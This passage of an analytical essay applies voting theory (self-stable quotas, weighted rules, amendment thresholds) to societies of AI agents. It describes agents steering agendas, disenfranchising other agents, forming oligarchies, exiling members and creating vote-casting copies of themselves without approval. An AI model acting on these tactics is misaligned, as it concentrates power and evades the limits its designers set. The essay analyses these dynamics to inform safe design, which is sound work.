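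I don't think this evidence is very reassuring about agenda power, though, because a chair who likes the status quo can keep it perfectly stable by preventing any proposal from coming to a vote. Ali and colleagues cite findings that committee chairs in the US Congress have disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, a 1987 article, adds that agendas used in practice give an agenda setter more influence over strategic voters than the standard models allowed.

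Agent societies of five or ten members may be more exposed to agenda control than legislatures, because they are small enough for the yolk to be large and may have none of the procedures that steady a legislature. But if more than half the agents are copies with the same preferences, their favourite option is unbeaten and there is no cycle to exploit. The correlation that weakens a high quota therefore removes this danger. The riskiest mixture is probably several groups of similar size, each running on a different model and with different interests, much like the three teams above.

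### Who holds the agenda in an agent society

An agent with the sole right to propose has the coordinator's power. Opening that right to everyone, as in Rehm's fishery, takes away the coordinator's control over where the process stops. Once rule z was in force, any of the nine agents could propose X again and win unanimously. But rule a would still beat X in the next vote, so the cycle would remain.

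When several agents propose at once, the software has to put their proposals in some order. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) lists ways parliaments do this, including the speaker's choice, the order of submission, and taking the most extreme proposal first. It also shows that if voters follow their preferences, a computer can quickly find an order that makes a chosen option win, whenever such an order exists. The program needs to know how everyone will vote, which is hard to find out with people, but software with access to copies of the agents' models could test the copies on each proposal before the real vote.

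The same software may summarise long proposals for agents that can't read everything. A summary of b that mentions Team 1's 55 hours but omits Team 2's 10 could win b votes that it would lose if agents read the full text. Researchers have separately tested how ballot wording affects agents.

The designers control the agenda indirectly, because they decide what can be proposed. They can use this to protect a starting rule without raising the quota. If they exclude a, X beats both remaining rules and the group keeps X. This works only if the designers can tell in advance which option is dangerous, and it would block a even if a were an improvement.

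A less restrictive safeguard lets the agents amend a proposal as often as they like but requires the final version to beat X in a last vote. The coordinator could still steer the amendments to z, but all nine agents would then vote for X. Only a could replace X. The safeguard works only if the last vote is against the original rule. If each proposal only has to beat the rule currently in force, the coordinator can present a, b and z as three separate proposals, and the society ends up at z again.

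## Can a voting rule survive a vote on itself?

In the examples so far, the quota stayed the same while the agents voted on something else, such as a spending cap. But the quota is a rule that agents may be able to vote on too. In Emergence World, for example, seven of the ten agents could vote to lower the 70% threshold for amendments.

Barbera and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative can defeat it in a vote held under the rule itself. In a group of ten, for example, a quota of seven is self-stable if no other quota would get seven votes against it. They found that a draft constitution for the European Union contained a rule that governed its own replacement. Where ministers had to decide unanimously, national leaders could let them decide by qualified majority instead, but only if the leaders agreed unanimously.

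The theory assumes that every voter has an equal vote. Gafni (2025) drops this assumption in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* and gets bleaker results. The theory also starts with groups that use one quota for every decision, including changes to the quota itself. Barbera and Jackson call such constitutions "dangerously simplistic" and propose a separate rule for amendments.

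### What a voter wants from a quota

Predicting a vote between two quotas requires knowing which quota each voter prefers. Barbera and Jackson derive this preference from what voters expect to want later. The group chooses its quota before anyone knows which issue will come up. Once an issue arises, each voter learns whether it favours the change or the status quo, and the group votes. Voter *i* favours the change with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the others. A voter scores 1 if it gets the outcome it favours and 0 if it doesn't, so a quota's value to a voter is the probability that the voter gets the outcome it favours. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this probability "responsiveness".

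The timing matters because voters who already know their sides can't usefully change the quota. Suppose a change has five supporters and needs six votes. The five would like to lower the quota to five, but that also takes six votes. *Stable constitutions* (Jeong and Kim, 2023) studies voters who already know what they want and shows that the same constitutions are stable whether their preferences are private or public.

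For a quota of *q*, voter *i*'s chance of getting its way is

Uᵢ(*q*) = *p*ᵢ × Pr(at least *q* − 1 others favour the change) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × Pr(at most *q* − 1 others favour the change).

The first half covers the issues on which the voter favours the change. Its own yes counts towards the quota, so the change passes if at least *q* − 1 others vote yes. The second half covers the issues on which the voter favours the status quo and votes no. The change then fails if at most *q* − 1 others vote yes. The probability that exactly *k* others vote yes is found by taking each possible group of *k* others, multiplying the chance that all its members vote yes by the chance that the rest of the others vote no, and adding up the results.

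Raising the quota by one, say from four to five, changes the outcome only when exactly four voters favour a change, which then fails instead of passing. A voter should therefore oppose the increase if it would probably be one of those four. A voter is more likely to be among the supporters when there are more of them. So each voter's best quota is the smallest number of supporters that would probably include it, and quotas get steadily worse for that voter as they move away from this number in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Voters who favour change more often than others prefer the same quota or a lower one.

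### When all the agents are alike

Suppose every voter has the same *p*. Barbera and Jackson's Theorem 1 shows that simple majority is then the only self-stable quota, whatever *p* is. (With an even number of voters, exactly half the votes does equally well, so a group of ten has two self-stable quotas, five and six.)

Even when five agents each favour only one change in ten, a quota of three serves them slightly better than a higher one. Each agent's chance of getting its way is 0.690 at a quota of one, 0.887 at two, 0.902 at three, and just over 0.900 at four and five. If they each favour nine changes in ten, the same figures run in the opposite order, and three is still the best quota.

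Majority rule disappoints the fewest voters, and identical voters are equally likely to be among them, so each does best under that rule. A low *p* makes a change unlikely to pass under any quota, but it gives an agent no reason to expect to be in the minority when the group divides. Which rule is best for a voter depends on how that voter compares with the others.

The theorem implies that a designer can't rely on a supermajority rule to survive a vote by identical agents. Ten agents with *p* = 0.6 and a quota of seven would each gain 0.05 by moving to six, so all ten would vote to lower it. They would drop even a unanimity rule, because all of them would vote to do so. The self-governing agents that Niranjani and colleagues studied come close to this case, since they all run on the same model with the same settings. They already decided by simple majority, and under Theorem 1 such agents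 have no reason to replace it.

### A group in which no quota survives

When agents differ in how likely they are to favour change, there may be no self-stable quota. Barbera and Jackson show this with an example of five voters. A, B and C each favour change with probability 1/2, D with probability 3/8 and E with probability 3/16. The formula gives each agent's chance of getting the outcome it favours.

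| Quota | A, B and C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.251 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.605 | 0.465 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.684 | 0.824 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.821 |

A, B and C like a quota of two best, D likes three and E likes four. Suppose the group starts with simple majority, a quota of three. A, B and C prefer two, and their three votes are enough to adopt it. But now any two agents can change the quota, and D and E both prefer three. They raise it again, over the objections of the other three. A, B and C can then lower it once more, and so on without end. (The working paper numbers the voters 1 to 5 and says that 3 and 4 raise the quota, a misprint for 4 and 5.)

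The other quotas don't last either. All five agents would lower a quota of five to four, and everyone except E would lower a quota of four to three. All five would raise a quota of one.

The loop starts only if agents will act on very small gains. A, B and C each gain 1/512 by moving from three to two, which means one more decision in 512 goes their way. If changing the quota takes more effort than that is worth, they will leave it at three, and the loop never starts. Barbera and Jackson point out that slightly different probabilities produce the same instability, so it doesn't depend on these exact numbers. But if A, B and C stay at 1/2, their gain is at most about 0.02 for any probabilities of D and E that leave the group without a stable quota.

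### Ruling out the lowest quotas

The loop includes a quota of two out of five, which lets a minority change the rules. Quotas below a majority also cause trouble for ordinary decisions. If five votes out of ten can change a spending cap, five agents can raise it and the other five can lower it again. The damage is smaller for decisions that nobody can reverse.

Theorem 3 shows that a self-stable quota always exists if the group can't choose one below a simple majority. One such quota is the median of the voters' preferred quotas, after any below a simple majority are raised to it. In the five-agent example, the preferred quotas of A, B and C rise to three, D already wants three, and E wants four. The median is three, and E alone can't raise it.

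Barbera and Jackson caution, in an earlier version of the paper, that nothing may stop voters who want a quota below a majority from adopting one. A ban on such quotas can't be a rule that the same vote could remove. In an agent society, a program could enforce the ban, for example, by blocking any quota below a majority even if the agents vote for it.

Theorem 2 identifies groups that have a self-stable quota even without this restriction:

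- If the median of the preferred quotas is at least a simple majority, that median is self-stable. At most half the voters want to go lower and at most half want to go higher, and neither side has enough votes.
- If no quota is self-stable for some group, one is self-stable for its mirror image, in which each voter's *p* becomes 1 − *p*.
- If there are only two kinds of voter, at least one quota is self-stable.
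- If the probabilities pair off evenly around one half, simple majority is self-stable.

In the mirror image of the five-agent group, D and E favour change with probabilities 5/8 and 13/16, and A, B and C stay at 1/2. A, B and C then prefer a quota of four, D prefers three and E prefers two. A quota of four is self-stable, because only D and E want to change it and they need four votes. The groups at risk are therefore those with a majority keener on change than the rest, since it may lower the quota so far that the minority can raise it again. A more cautious majority can raise the quota and keep it there. Since every group without a self-stable quota has a mirror image with one, Barbera and Jackson conclude that the problem affects less than "half" of possible groups.

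### How a majority can lose control of the quota

A self-stable quota need not be simple majority, and the voters who bring it about may regret it. Barbera and Jackson describe a group of ten in which six eager voters favour nearly every change (*p* = 0.99) and four cautious ones favour almost none (*p* = 0.01). The table shows each voter's chance of getting its way.

| Quota | Each of the six eager voters | Each of the four cautious voters |
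|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.953 | 0.066 |
| 7 | 0.047 | 0.972 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.990 |

Only quotas of seven and eight are self-stable. At either one, the six eager voters want a lower quota but don't have enough votes to adopt it. Quotas of nine and ten are unstable because all ten voters prefer eight, and quotas below four are unstable because all ten voters prefer four. At five or six, the eager voters have enough votes to move to four, their favourite. At four, the cautious voters have enough votes to move to eight.

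So if this group starts with simple majority, the eager voters first raise their chance of getting their way from 0.953 to 0.990. The cautious voters then cut that chance to 0.011, and the six eager voters cannot reverse the change.

The starting quota can also decide the final result. Another example has 16 voters, eleven eager and five cautious, with the same probabilities. Its self-stable quotas are 6, 12, 13 and 14. If the group starts at eleven, the eager voters lower the quota to six, and it stays there because the cautious voters are one vote short of raising it. Nearly every change then passes. If the group starts at twelve, the eager voters are one vote short of lowering the quota, and only about 4% of changes pass. A designer's choice between eleven and twelve therefore determines which result the group gets, and that result lasts as long as the voters' inclinations do.

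### Voters who look ahead

The six eager voters lose because they consider only the next vote. Gafni calls voters in models of this kind "myopic" and outlines an alternative. A group with enough votes to replace a rule may hold back because the replacement would lead to another rule that the group likes less than the original. If this is true of every such group, the original rule is stable.

Both examples change if the agents look ahead. The eager six can lower the quota from six to five and stop there. A quota of five gives them almost everything a quota of four would, and the four cautious voters are too few to raise it. In the five-agent loop, A, B and C can foresee that D and E would undo a quota of two. D and E could even raise it to four, which would reduce A, B and C's chance of getting their way from 0.678 to 0.570. A, B and C therefore do better to leave the quota at three.

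A pending issue can have the opposite effect and destabilize a stable quota. The earlier version of Barbera and Jackson's paper gives an example with eight voters, three with *p* = 0.01, two with *p* = 0.49 and three with *p* = 0.99. A quota of five is self-stable when the voters don't know which issue will come up. Suppose instead that they face an issue supported by the two voters with *p* = 0.49 and two of those with *p* = 0.99. It has four votes and needs five, but it would pass if the group first lowered the quota to four.

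With a quota of four, the middle voters would get their way today and lose only about 0.0006 on each later issue. The two eager supporters would gain both today and later. The third eager voter opposes today's issue but would gain an extra 0.48 on each later one. If it cares enough about the future, it provides the fifth vote for the lower quota.

This only works if the lower quota lasts. Once the issue is settled, the three cautious voters and the two middle ones prefer a quota of five to a quota of four, and they need only four votes to restore the higher one. A third eager voter that foresaw this would refuse to give up today's decision for a lower quota that would not last.

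### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

Barbera and Jackson assume that voters' preferences are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Theorem 1 holds without this assumption if the copies are interchangeable. When exactly six of ten copies favour a change, each has a six in ten chance of being among them, however closely their votes are correlated, so simple majority is still at least as good as any other quota. If all ten always vote alike, every agent gets its way at every quota. No agent then gains by changing the quota, so every quota is self-stable, but a high quota gives no more protection than a low one.

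Correlation causes more trouble when a society mixes models. Suppose six copies of one model always vote together, four copies of another do the same, and each team favours change half the time, independently of the other. At a quota of five or six, the larger team decides everything and the smaller one gets its way 50% of the time. At any lower quota either team can pass a change alone, and at any higher quota either team can block one, so the smaller team gets its way 75% of the time. Its preferences over quotas therefore have two peaks instead of one, and the proofs no longer apply. Barbera and Jackson acknowledge that some forms of correlation can do this. Simple majority still survives in this case, because the larger team always gets its way under it and the smaller one doesn't have the votes to change the quota.

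An agent's behaviour may also depend on which other models are in its group. In *NomicLaw* (2025), an experiment in which language models propose and vote on legal rules, agents changed their vote between consecutive rounds 72% of the time in groups of different models, but only 43% in groups that shared one model. The theory treats each voter's *p* as fixed, regardless of who the other voters are.

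The assumption of equal stakes matters more, because Theorem 1 fails without it. Suppose ten identical agents care three times as much about stopping a change they oppose as about passing one they favour. Each then wants a change to pass only if its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than three to one, which takes eight votes out of ten. All ten prefer a quota of eight, so simple majority is no longer self-stable. A supermajority rule imposed by a designer can therefore survive a vote among copies if the copies care sufficiently more about stopping changes they oppose than about passing ones they favour.

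Stakes in agent societies can be very unequal. In Rehm's fishery, the test run before a vote sometimes revealed whom an exile law would remove. Agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B voted for their own proposals 85% of the time when the law would remove another agent, and 3% of the time when it would remove the proposer. Agents that expect to face more such laws have good reason to want a high quota. Barbera and Jackson show that when stakes are unequal, a group may have no self-stable quota, even if it has only two kinds of voter.

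The theory assumes that voters act on any gain, however small, and calculate it correctly, but language models may do neither. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) distinguishes a model that votes sincerely from one that tries to gain by misreporting its preferences but miscalculates how the voting rule works. Similarly, an agent that leaves a bad quota alone may be satisfied with it or may have miscalculated.

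A model may also tend to keep what is already in place, but perhaps only if the model chose it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that language models tended to stick to an earlier answer when they could see it and it was their own. When the researchers told a model that the answer came from another model, seeing it made no significant difference. The model changed its mind 33.2% of the time when it saw the answer and 31.3% when it didn't. These were answers to questions, not votes on rules, but if the pattern carries over, agents would be slower to replace a quota they had adopted themselves than one their designers had imposed.

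The remaining assumption is that each voter's inclination to favour change is a given. Researchers can at best estimate this inclination in people. Barbera and Jackson suggest using US senators' voting records to test whether those who most often favour change also oppose raising the threshold for ending a debate. Researchers could run the same test on the logs of an agent society, but its designers can also alter the agents' inclinations through training or instructions.

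Theorem 1 implies that altering it equally for a group of identical agents would not change which quota survives, but altering it for only some agents can determine whether any quota survives, as happens with D and E in the five-agent group and its mirror image.

A small change in instructions may be enough to cause a shift of that size. Rehm held a law and the situation fixed and added short notes to the agents' instructions. Support for a law that removed the voting agent itself ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on a single sentence of framing. Those votes concerned removal, not quotas, so they don't show how far a sentence would move an agent's general inclination to favour change. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a quota that is self-stable under one set of instructions will remain so under another.

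## Do unequal votes tend towards rule by a few?

The voters in Barbera and Jackson's theory can change the quota, but each always has one vote. Agents that can rewrite their constitution might also change whose votes count, and simple majority is much less safe against that than against changes to the quota.

Suppose agents A to E decide everything by simple majority, and each is equally likely to want yes or no on any issue, independently of the others. An agent gets its way when at least two of the other four agree with it, which has probability 0.6875. A then proposes that only A, B and C should vote in future. Each of the three would get its way when at least one of the other two agreed with it, which has probability 0.75. D and E would get their way half the time, by chance. A, B and C all gain from the proposal, and their three votes are enough to pass it.

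They gain because a vote counts for more in a small group. With these beliefs, an agent's chance of getting its way is one half plus half the chance that its vote decides the result. This happens when the others split evenly, which has a chance of 3/8 with four others and 1/2 with two. A, B and C each get their way on one more decision in sixteen, while D and E each do so on three fewer, so the average chance across all five falls from 0.6875 to 0.65.

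A larger society needs more steps, because each majority vote can exclude just under half of the voters. Seventeen agents out of 33 can restrict the vote to themselves. Nine of those 17 can then do the same, followed by five of the nine and three of the five. The agents who keep the vote gain from each change.

### Weights, oligarchies and dictators

Removing an agent's vote is the crudest way to make votes unequal. Weighted voting gives each agent a number of votes, called its weight, and a proposal passes when the yes votes exceed a threshold of at least half the total. An agent's influence can be very different from its weight. If three agents have 49, 49 and 2 votes and a proposal needs more than 50, any two of them can pass it, so the agent with 2 votes has as much influence as the others.

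A, B and C could use this to exclude D and E without taking away their votes. Suppose they give themselves 30 votes each and leave D and E with five each, with a threshold of 50. Any two of A, B and C have 60 votes, but one of them together with D and E has only 40, so D and E's votes never affect the result.

Under a dictatorship, one agent's vote decides everything. Under an oligarchy, a majority of a fixed subset of agents decides. Under a quasi-dictatorship, one agent has a veto but needs the support of at least one of certain partners to pass a proposal. The table shows how often each of the five agents gets its way under these kinds of rules.

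| What a proposal needs | A | B | C | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of all five | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| A majority of A, B and C | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Both A and B | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A, and either B or C | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| A alone | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The exclusion stops at three voters. Any further change takes two votes, say those of A and B. When A and B agree, they already get their way, and when they disagree, exactly one of them wins under any rule. So no rule can make both better off. For example, if they dropped C and required each other's consent, each would still get its way 75% of the time.

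### Rules that would choose themselves

Koray (2000), in *Self-selective social choice functions verify arrow and gibbard-satterthwaite theorems*, also arrived at dictatorship, but in a different way. Koray's voters rank any number of known options, and each prefers whichever voting rule would pick the option it likes better. A rule is self-selective if a vote held under it would keep it in place, whatever the rival rules and the rankings.

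Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025), in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, give an example of two familiar rules that fail this test. Three voters rank four options x, y, z, w, and two rank them y, z, w, x. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, the result is x. Under the points method, which gives four points for first place down to one for last, y wins by 17 to 14. The five voters then use the points method to choose between the two methods. The three who prefer x to y want plurality, and with only two candidates the points method follows the majority, so the group drops the points method in favor of plurality.

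With different rankings, plurality can also be voted out under its own rule. Suppose two of five voters put x first, the other three each put a different option first, and all three rank y above x. Plurality picks x and the points method picks y, so the three who prefer y outvote the other two and replace plurality with the points method.

Koray proved that dictatorship is the only self-selective rule among those that respect unanimous preferences and treat all options alike. A self-selective rule is one that would choose itself over other voting rules. The result follows from Arrow's theorem, because voters compare rules by the options those rules would pick, so a self-selective rule has to pick an option that would beat every other one head to head. Under dictatorship, the dictator's favourite always does, but under majority voting no option does when preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

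Hermida-Rivera and Kerman show that the result still holds when a rule faces only one rival at a time. Real referendums on voting systems usually offer such a choice between two, as in New Zealand in 1993, when voters replaced their system with 53.6% in favour of the new one. They also show that the result no longer applies if some option always beats every other by a majority. In that case, majority rule is self-selective, and it is the only self-selective rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally.

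If the group accepts chance, a rule that treats voters equally survives even without that assumption. The rule is to draw a voter at random and let that voter decide. In separate work, Hermida-Rivera (2025) derives it from a short list of democratic conditions. Under this lottery, each of the five agents above would get its way 60% of the time, which is less often than under simple majority, for as long as simple majority lasts.

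### What the voters expect, and what they do when indifferent

Koray's result applies only when there are at least three options, and it excludes supermajority rules because they favour the status quo. Gafni drops both restrictions. Gafni's voters face yes-or-no decisions. Like the voters in Barbera and Jackson, they want a rule that will often produce the outcome they prefer, but the alternatives to the current rule can include rules that treat voters unequally. The results depend on what the voters expect of future decisions and on how they vote when a change would make no difference to them.

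An expectation, or belief, assigns a probability to each possible pattern of yes and no votes, and all the voters share it. A rule counts as stable on the pessimistic standard if it survives under every belief, and on the optimistic standard if it survives under at least one. Gafni also studies one natural belief, used in the five-agent example, that each voter votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no.

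Gafni proves that under that belief, if indifferent voters may vote for change, dictatorship is the only stable rule among "simple games". In a simple game, an extra yes vote never defeats a proposal, a unanimous yes always passes it and a unanimous no always defeats it, so every quota rule and every weighted rule is a simple game.

To prove this, take any other rule and, among the winning coalitions that need every member to win, pick the largest. If it has only one member, that agent can pass a proposal to make itself dictator. Otherwise, choose two members, *i* and *j*. The coalition loses without *i*, so remove *i* and add outsiders for as long as the group still loses. Do the same with *j* removed instead. Then propose changing the old rule only to let these two enlarged groups win. Agent *i* loses when the first group votes yes against it and gains when the second group, to which it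 belongs, votes yes. Every pattern of votes is equally likely, so the two effects cancel for *i*, and likewise for *j*. Every other member of the coalition belongs to both groups and gains. If *i* and *j* vote yes when indifferent, the coalition has the votes to change the rule.

Gafni's theorem shows that only dictatorship is safe from replacement under these assumptions, but it doesn't show that societies end up with dictatorship. If the current rule is that both A and B must agree, the proof replaces it with a rule that also passes a proposal when either of them has the support of C, D and E together. A and B do exactly as well as before and the other three gain, so this step spreads power instead of concentrating it. If a change takes at least two agents to pass, the group can't move to dictatorship in one vote, because some agent whose support is necessary would be worse off.

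If every rival must be a weighted rule, one more rule survives, the quasi-dictatorship in which the veto player needs the support of any one other agent. With five agents, the veto player gets its way in 31 decisions out of 32 and each of the others in 17 out of 32. The others would drop to 16 under a dictatorship, so they refuse to change to one.

If indifferent voters keep the status quo, three kinds of simple game meet even the pessimistic standard: dictatorship, three-member oligarchy and quasi-dictatorship. In all three, the right one or two agents are always enough to pass a proposal. Two such agents can't both gain from a change, for the same reason that A and B couldn't.

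If a voting rule sometimes requires three agents to pass a proposal, some beliefs about future proposals would lead those three to replace the rule. Suppose A, B and C can pass a proposal together but no two of them can, and they expect every future proposal to be supported by two of them and opposed by everyone else, with each of the three equally likely to be the opponent. Under the current rule every such proposal fails, so each of the three gets its way a third of the time, when it is the one opposed. If any two of the three could decide, each would get its way two thirds of the time. All three therefore vote for that rule, and simple majority among five agents becomes a three-member oligarchy.

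If indifferent voters may vote for change, no simple game meets the pessimistic standard. Even a dictator might give up its power if it were certain that the new rule would always produce the outcome it wanted.

Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, also found that only a few weighted rules of a very particular form are self-stable. They suggested that this may be why societies use more conservative rules for changing the voting rule. Gafni says the two lists are the same, although Azrieli and Kim considered only independent voters and allowed any rival rule, including rules that involve chance.

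*Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) assumes that voters want as much power as possible, and drops the assumption that they have any idea how they will vote. A change to the voting rule passes if some members of a winning coalition gain power and none of them loses any. Every stable rule then has a veto player. A three-member oligarchy has none, so it is not stable under this stricter test.

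### Agents that look ahead

All of these voters consider only the next vote, and the agents who help to exclude others may be excluded later. When five agents out of nine restrict the vote to themselves, two of the five stand to lose their votes in the next round. Those two would end with a 50% chance of getting their way, down from about 64% at the start. If they can foresee this, they should refuse to support the first restriction.

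Gafni computed which weighted rules are stable when agents have such foresight, for groups of three to five independent, unbiased agents. A coalition now changes the rule only if it prefers both the next rule and the one at the end of the path. With three agents, foresight makes no additional rules stable. With four, it raises the number of stable rules from 30 to 40, out of 80, and with five, from 80 to 166, out of 1,683. One of the rules that is stable only with foresight gives one agent two votes and the other four one each, and requires four votes out of six. The first agent gets its way 81% of the time and the others 62.5%, a better average than under any rule that is stable without foresight.

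Foresight doesn't prevent oligarchy under simple majority with five agents, though. A, B and C can move straight to a three-member oligarchy, which is stable, so later votes don't threaten them.

A quota of four is more stable than simple majority. Under that quota, each agent gets its way only 62.5% of the time, so all five would prefer simple majority if it would last. But simple majority would then let some three agents exclude the other two. Any four who vote to lower the quota must include at least one of those two, so they can't all expect to gain, and the group keeps the quota of four. The equal-vote theory misses this argument for a supermajority.

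Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, develop a general theory of this kind of foresight and describe which constitutions last, depending on which one a society starts with. Such foresight is difficult for voters, who have 1,683 weighted rules to think through even in a group of five. Gafni has no general construction showing that foresight preserves additional rules in larger groups.

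### How far beliefs can protect a rule

On the optimistic standard, every weighted rule is stable, whichever way indifferent agents vote. Suppose all five agents expect one future decision to matter more than the rest put together, with A and B in favour and C, D and E against. Simple majority gives C, D and E the result they want, so they vote down any rival rule that would give a different result. If a rival differs from simple majority only on less important decisions, the same reasoning applies to the most important of those.

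The existence of such a belief is little comfort to designers unless their agents hold it. Beliefs do help in one realistic case, when the agents always agree. Such agents gain nothing by excluding each other, just as they gain nothing by changing the quota. But then only their habit of voting against pointless changes protects the existing rule, and a model that tends to approve any proposal would vote the rule away for no reason.

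In groups that mix models, the relevant voters may be the models instead of the agents. Suppose nine agents consist of three copies each of three models, and the copies always vote together. Under simple majority, the group is then already a three-member oligarchy. If the models are independent and unbiased, the outcome matches each model's vote 75% of the time, and no two models can both improve on that. If five models have equal numbers of copies, three of them can disenfranchise the other two, as A, B and C did. So adding more kinds of model makes a quota more effective but also creates a reason to take votes away.

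### Who has a vote

A society cannot become an oligarchy if every rule must count all votes equally. Under that restriction, Gafni finds that simple majority is the only stable rule when agents are independent and equally likely to favour change, and indifferent agents keep the status quo. Barbera and Jackson found much the same.

Like the ban on quotas below a majority, this restriction has to be an enforced limit, because A, B and C could repeal an article of the constitution with the same three votes they need to exclude D and E. It also has to be the right restriction, because ruling out bad rules can let in others. Koray and Slinko (2008), in *Self-selective social choice functions*, let a constitution rule out inefficient rules, but Gafni notes that this adds to the surviving rules a kind of anti-dictatorship, a rule that systematically goes against one voter.

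Equal votes alone don't prevent rule by a few if the agents control the membership. In Rehm's fishery, a majority can exile a member. If exile also ends the right to vote, three agents out of five can remove the other two, and every remaining member still has one vote. Admission can have the same effect. If A can create four copies of itself that always vote as it does, and each copy gets a vote, A controls five votes out of nine. This requires no amendment to the rules if agents can create copies without approval.

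A high quota makes it harder to exclude agents from the vote but doesn't prevent it. If ten independent, unbiased agents need seven votes to pass a proposal, each agent gets its way about 58% of the time. Seven of them can pass a rule that restricts the vote to themselves and lets a majority of the seven decide, which raises each member's chance of getting its way to about 66%.

Whether agents want a small membership also depends on what they vote about. Suppose five members share 100 hours of computing time equally. Three of them can raise their shares from 20 hours to 33 by removing the other two, and two of those three can then raise theirs to 50 by removing the third. The last two each have a veto, so neither can remove the other. If the votes are about questions of fact, and all the agents want the right answer, more members help, because independent errors tend to cancel out.

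Gafni models a mixture of the two motives. Suppose a member's share of the resources gets 60% of the weight and the accuracy of decisions 40%, and each voter is right 60% of the time. A committee of 217 is then stable, but so are a dictatorship and a small oligarchy, and the starting membership determines which one the group reaches. When the share gets 90% of the weight, no large committee is stable. The stable committee also shrinks as voters become more accurate, since each needs less help from the others. Gafni suggests that AI could shrink it in this way by improving voters' judgement.

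This restraint on exclusion is probably weak among copies of one model, because it depends on voters making independent errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that adding copies barely improved a vote's accuracy. Copies that also compete for computing time would therefore have a motive to shrink the group and little reason not to.

The closest real cases are decentralised autonomous organisations, online bodies whose members vote with tradable tokens and whose software carries out the result. Gafni cites a study of four large ones in which the top three or four token holders could together decide almost every vote. Another study found that the balance of voting power had shifted shortly before more than 14% of decisions. These figures fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because a few holders could come to dominate such an organisation by buying tokens, without anyone voting to change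 the rules.

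## Does a harder procedure for amendments protect the rules?

When one quota governs everything, any coalition large enough to win an ordinary vote can also rewrite the voting rule. To prevent this, most constitutions make it harder to change the voting rule than to pass an ordinary decision. Barbera and Jackson write such a constitution as (*s*, *S*), where *s* is the number of votes needed for an ordinary decision and *S* is the number needed to replace *s* with another quota. They suggest thinking of the US Senate as a (60, 67) constitution, because it takes 60 of the 100 senators to end a debate and 67 to change the Senate's rules.

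A pair of quotas, *s* for ordinary decisions and *S* for replacing *s*, is self-stable if no other ordinary quota would win *S* votes against *s*. Among the five agents who kept switching between quotas of two and three, A, B and C would vote to lower the quota from three to two. If replacing it takes four votes, they are one vote short, and simple majority stays in place.

### Pairs that survive in every group

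Barbera and Jackson's Theorem 4 identifies two kinds of pair that are self-stable whatever the voters' inclinations.

One arrangement uses simple majority for ordinary decisions but requires unanimity to change that rule. Simple majority disappoints as few voters as possible on every issue, so no other quota can give all of them a better chance of getting their way. Whatever new quota is proposed, at least one voter will therefore vote against it, which is enough to block the change.

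The other sets the quota for ordinary decisions at the median of the voters' preferred quotas. Its amendment quota can be anything from a simple majority upwards, because neither the voters who want a higher ordinary quota nor those who want a lower one are a majority.

A designer can specify the first pair without knowing anything about the voters. The second must fit a particular group, and may stop fitting if its members' inclinations change. The second pair can also be unattractive. In the five-agent group, the median preferred quota is two, so the stable arrangement would let any two agents change a spending cap.

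In groups with an odd number of voters, simple majority is also safe when changing it takes all but one of the votes. Every other pair of ordinary and amendment quotas fails in some group. No amendment quota can always protect an ordinary quota above simple majority, because identical agents would vote unanimously to lower it.

### When two thirds is not enough

A common arrangement requires a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two thirds for amendments, but it isn't on the list of safe pairs. Suppose ten agents form their preferences independently. Seven of them each favour 70% of proposed changes, and the other three each favour 10%. The table shows each agent's chance of getting its way.

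| Quota for ordinary decisions | Each of the seven | Each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| 5 | 0.703 | 0.367 |
| 4 | 0.723 | 0.194 |

With ten agents, a two-thirds quota for amendments requires seven votes. The seven agents who are keener on change have just enough votes to lower the ordinary quota from six to four, and the other three can't raise it again. An amendment quota of eight would have prevented the change.

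Barbera and Jackson's own example is the group of 16 with eleven eager voters and five cautious ones. A simple majority is nine votes and two thirds is eleven, so the eager voters meet both thresholds and can lower the ordinary quota to six. This gains them only about one decision in 15,000, so the example is a rather weak warning. In the ten-agent case, the gain is much larger.

Their Theorem 5 shows that, in groups with an even number of voters, simple majority with a two-thirds amendment quota is self-stable if between a third and two thirds of the voters are above average in their inclination to favour a change. A voter is above average if its odds of favouring a change, *p* / (1 − *p*), exceed a weighted average of the other voters' odds. In the ten-agent example, seven voters are above average, which is just over the two-thirds limit.

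As a rule of thumb, a society that mixes models should set its amendment quota higher than the size of its largest bloc. If seven of ten agents are copies of one model and tend to vote together, a quota of seven doesn't protect the other three, because the bloc can pass amendments without their votes.

### A lower quota that leads round a higher one

California required a larger majority to approve school bonds than to change that requirement, so Proposition 39 could lower the two-thirds threshold for bonds with less than two thirds of the vote. Barbera and Jackson call such an arrangement "inherently unstable".

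Such a rule can still last a long time, since someone has to propose the change and a majority has to want it. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 5* records that voters in November 2024 rejected a similar proposal, which would have lowered the threshold for local housing and public infrastructure bonds from two thirds to 55%. The higher threshold survived because most voters chose to keep it, but a majority could have lowered it.

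A low amendment quota also creates the opposite danger, that a temporary majority will make its decisions permanent. Suppose any six of ten agents can change any rule, including the amendment quota. Six agents raise the spending cap to 200 hours and then raise the amendment quota to ten. If five of the six later regret the higher cap, nine agents will want to repeal it, but repeal will require all ten.

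### Founding a constitution from nothing

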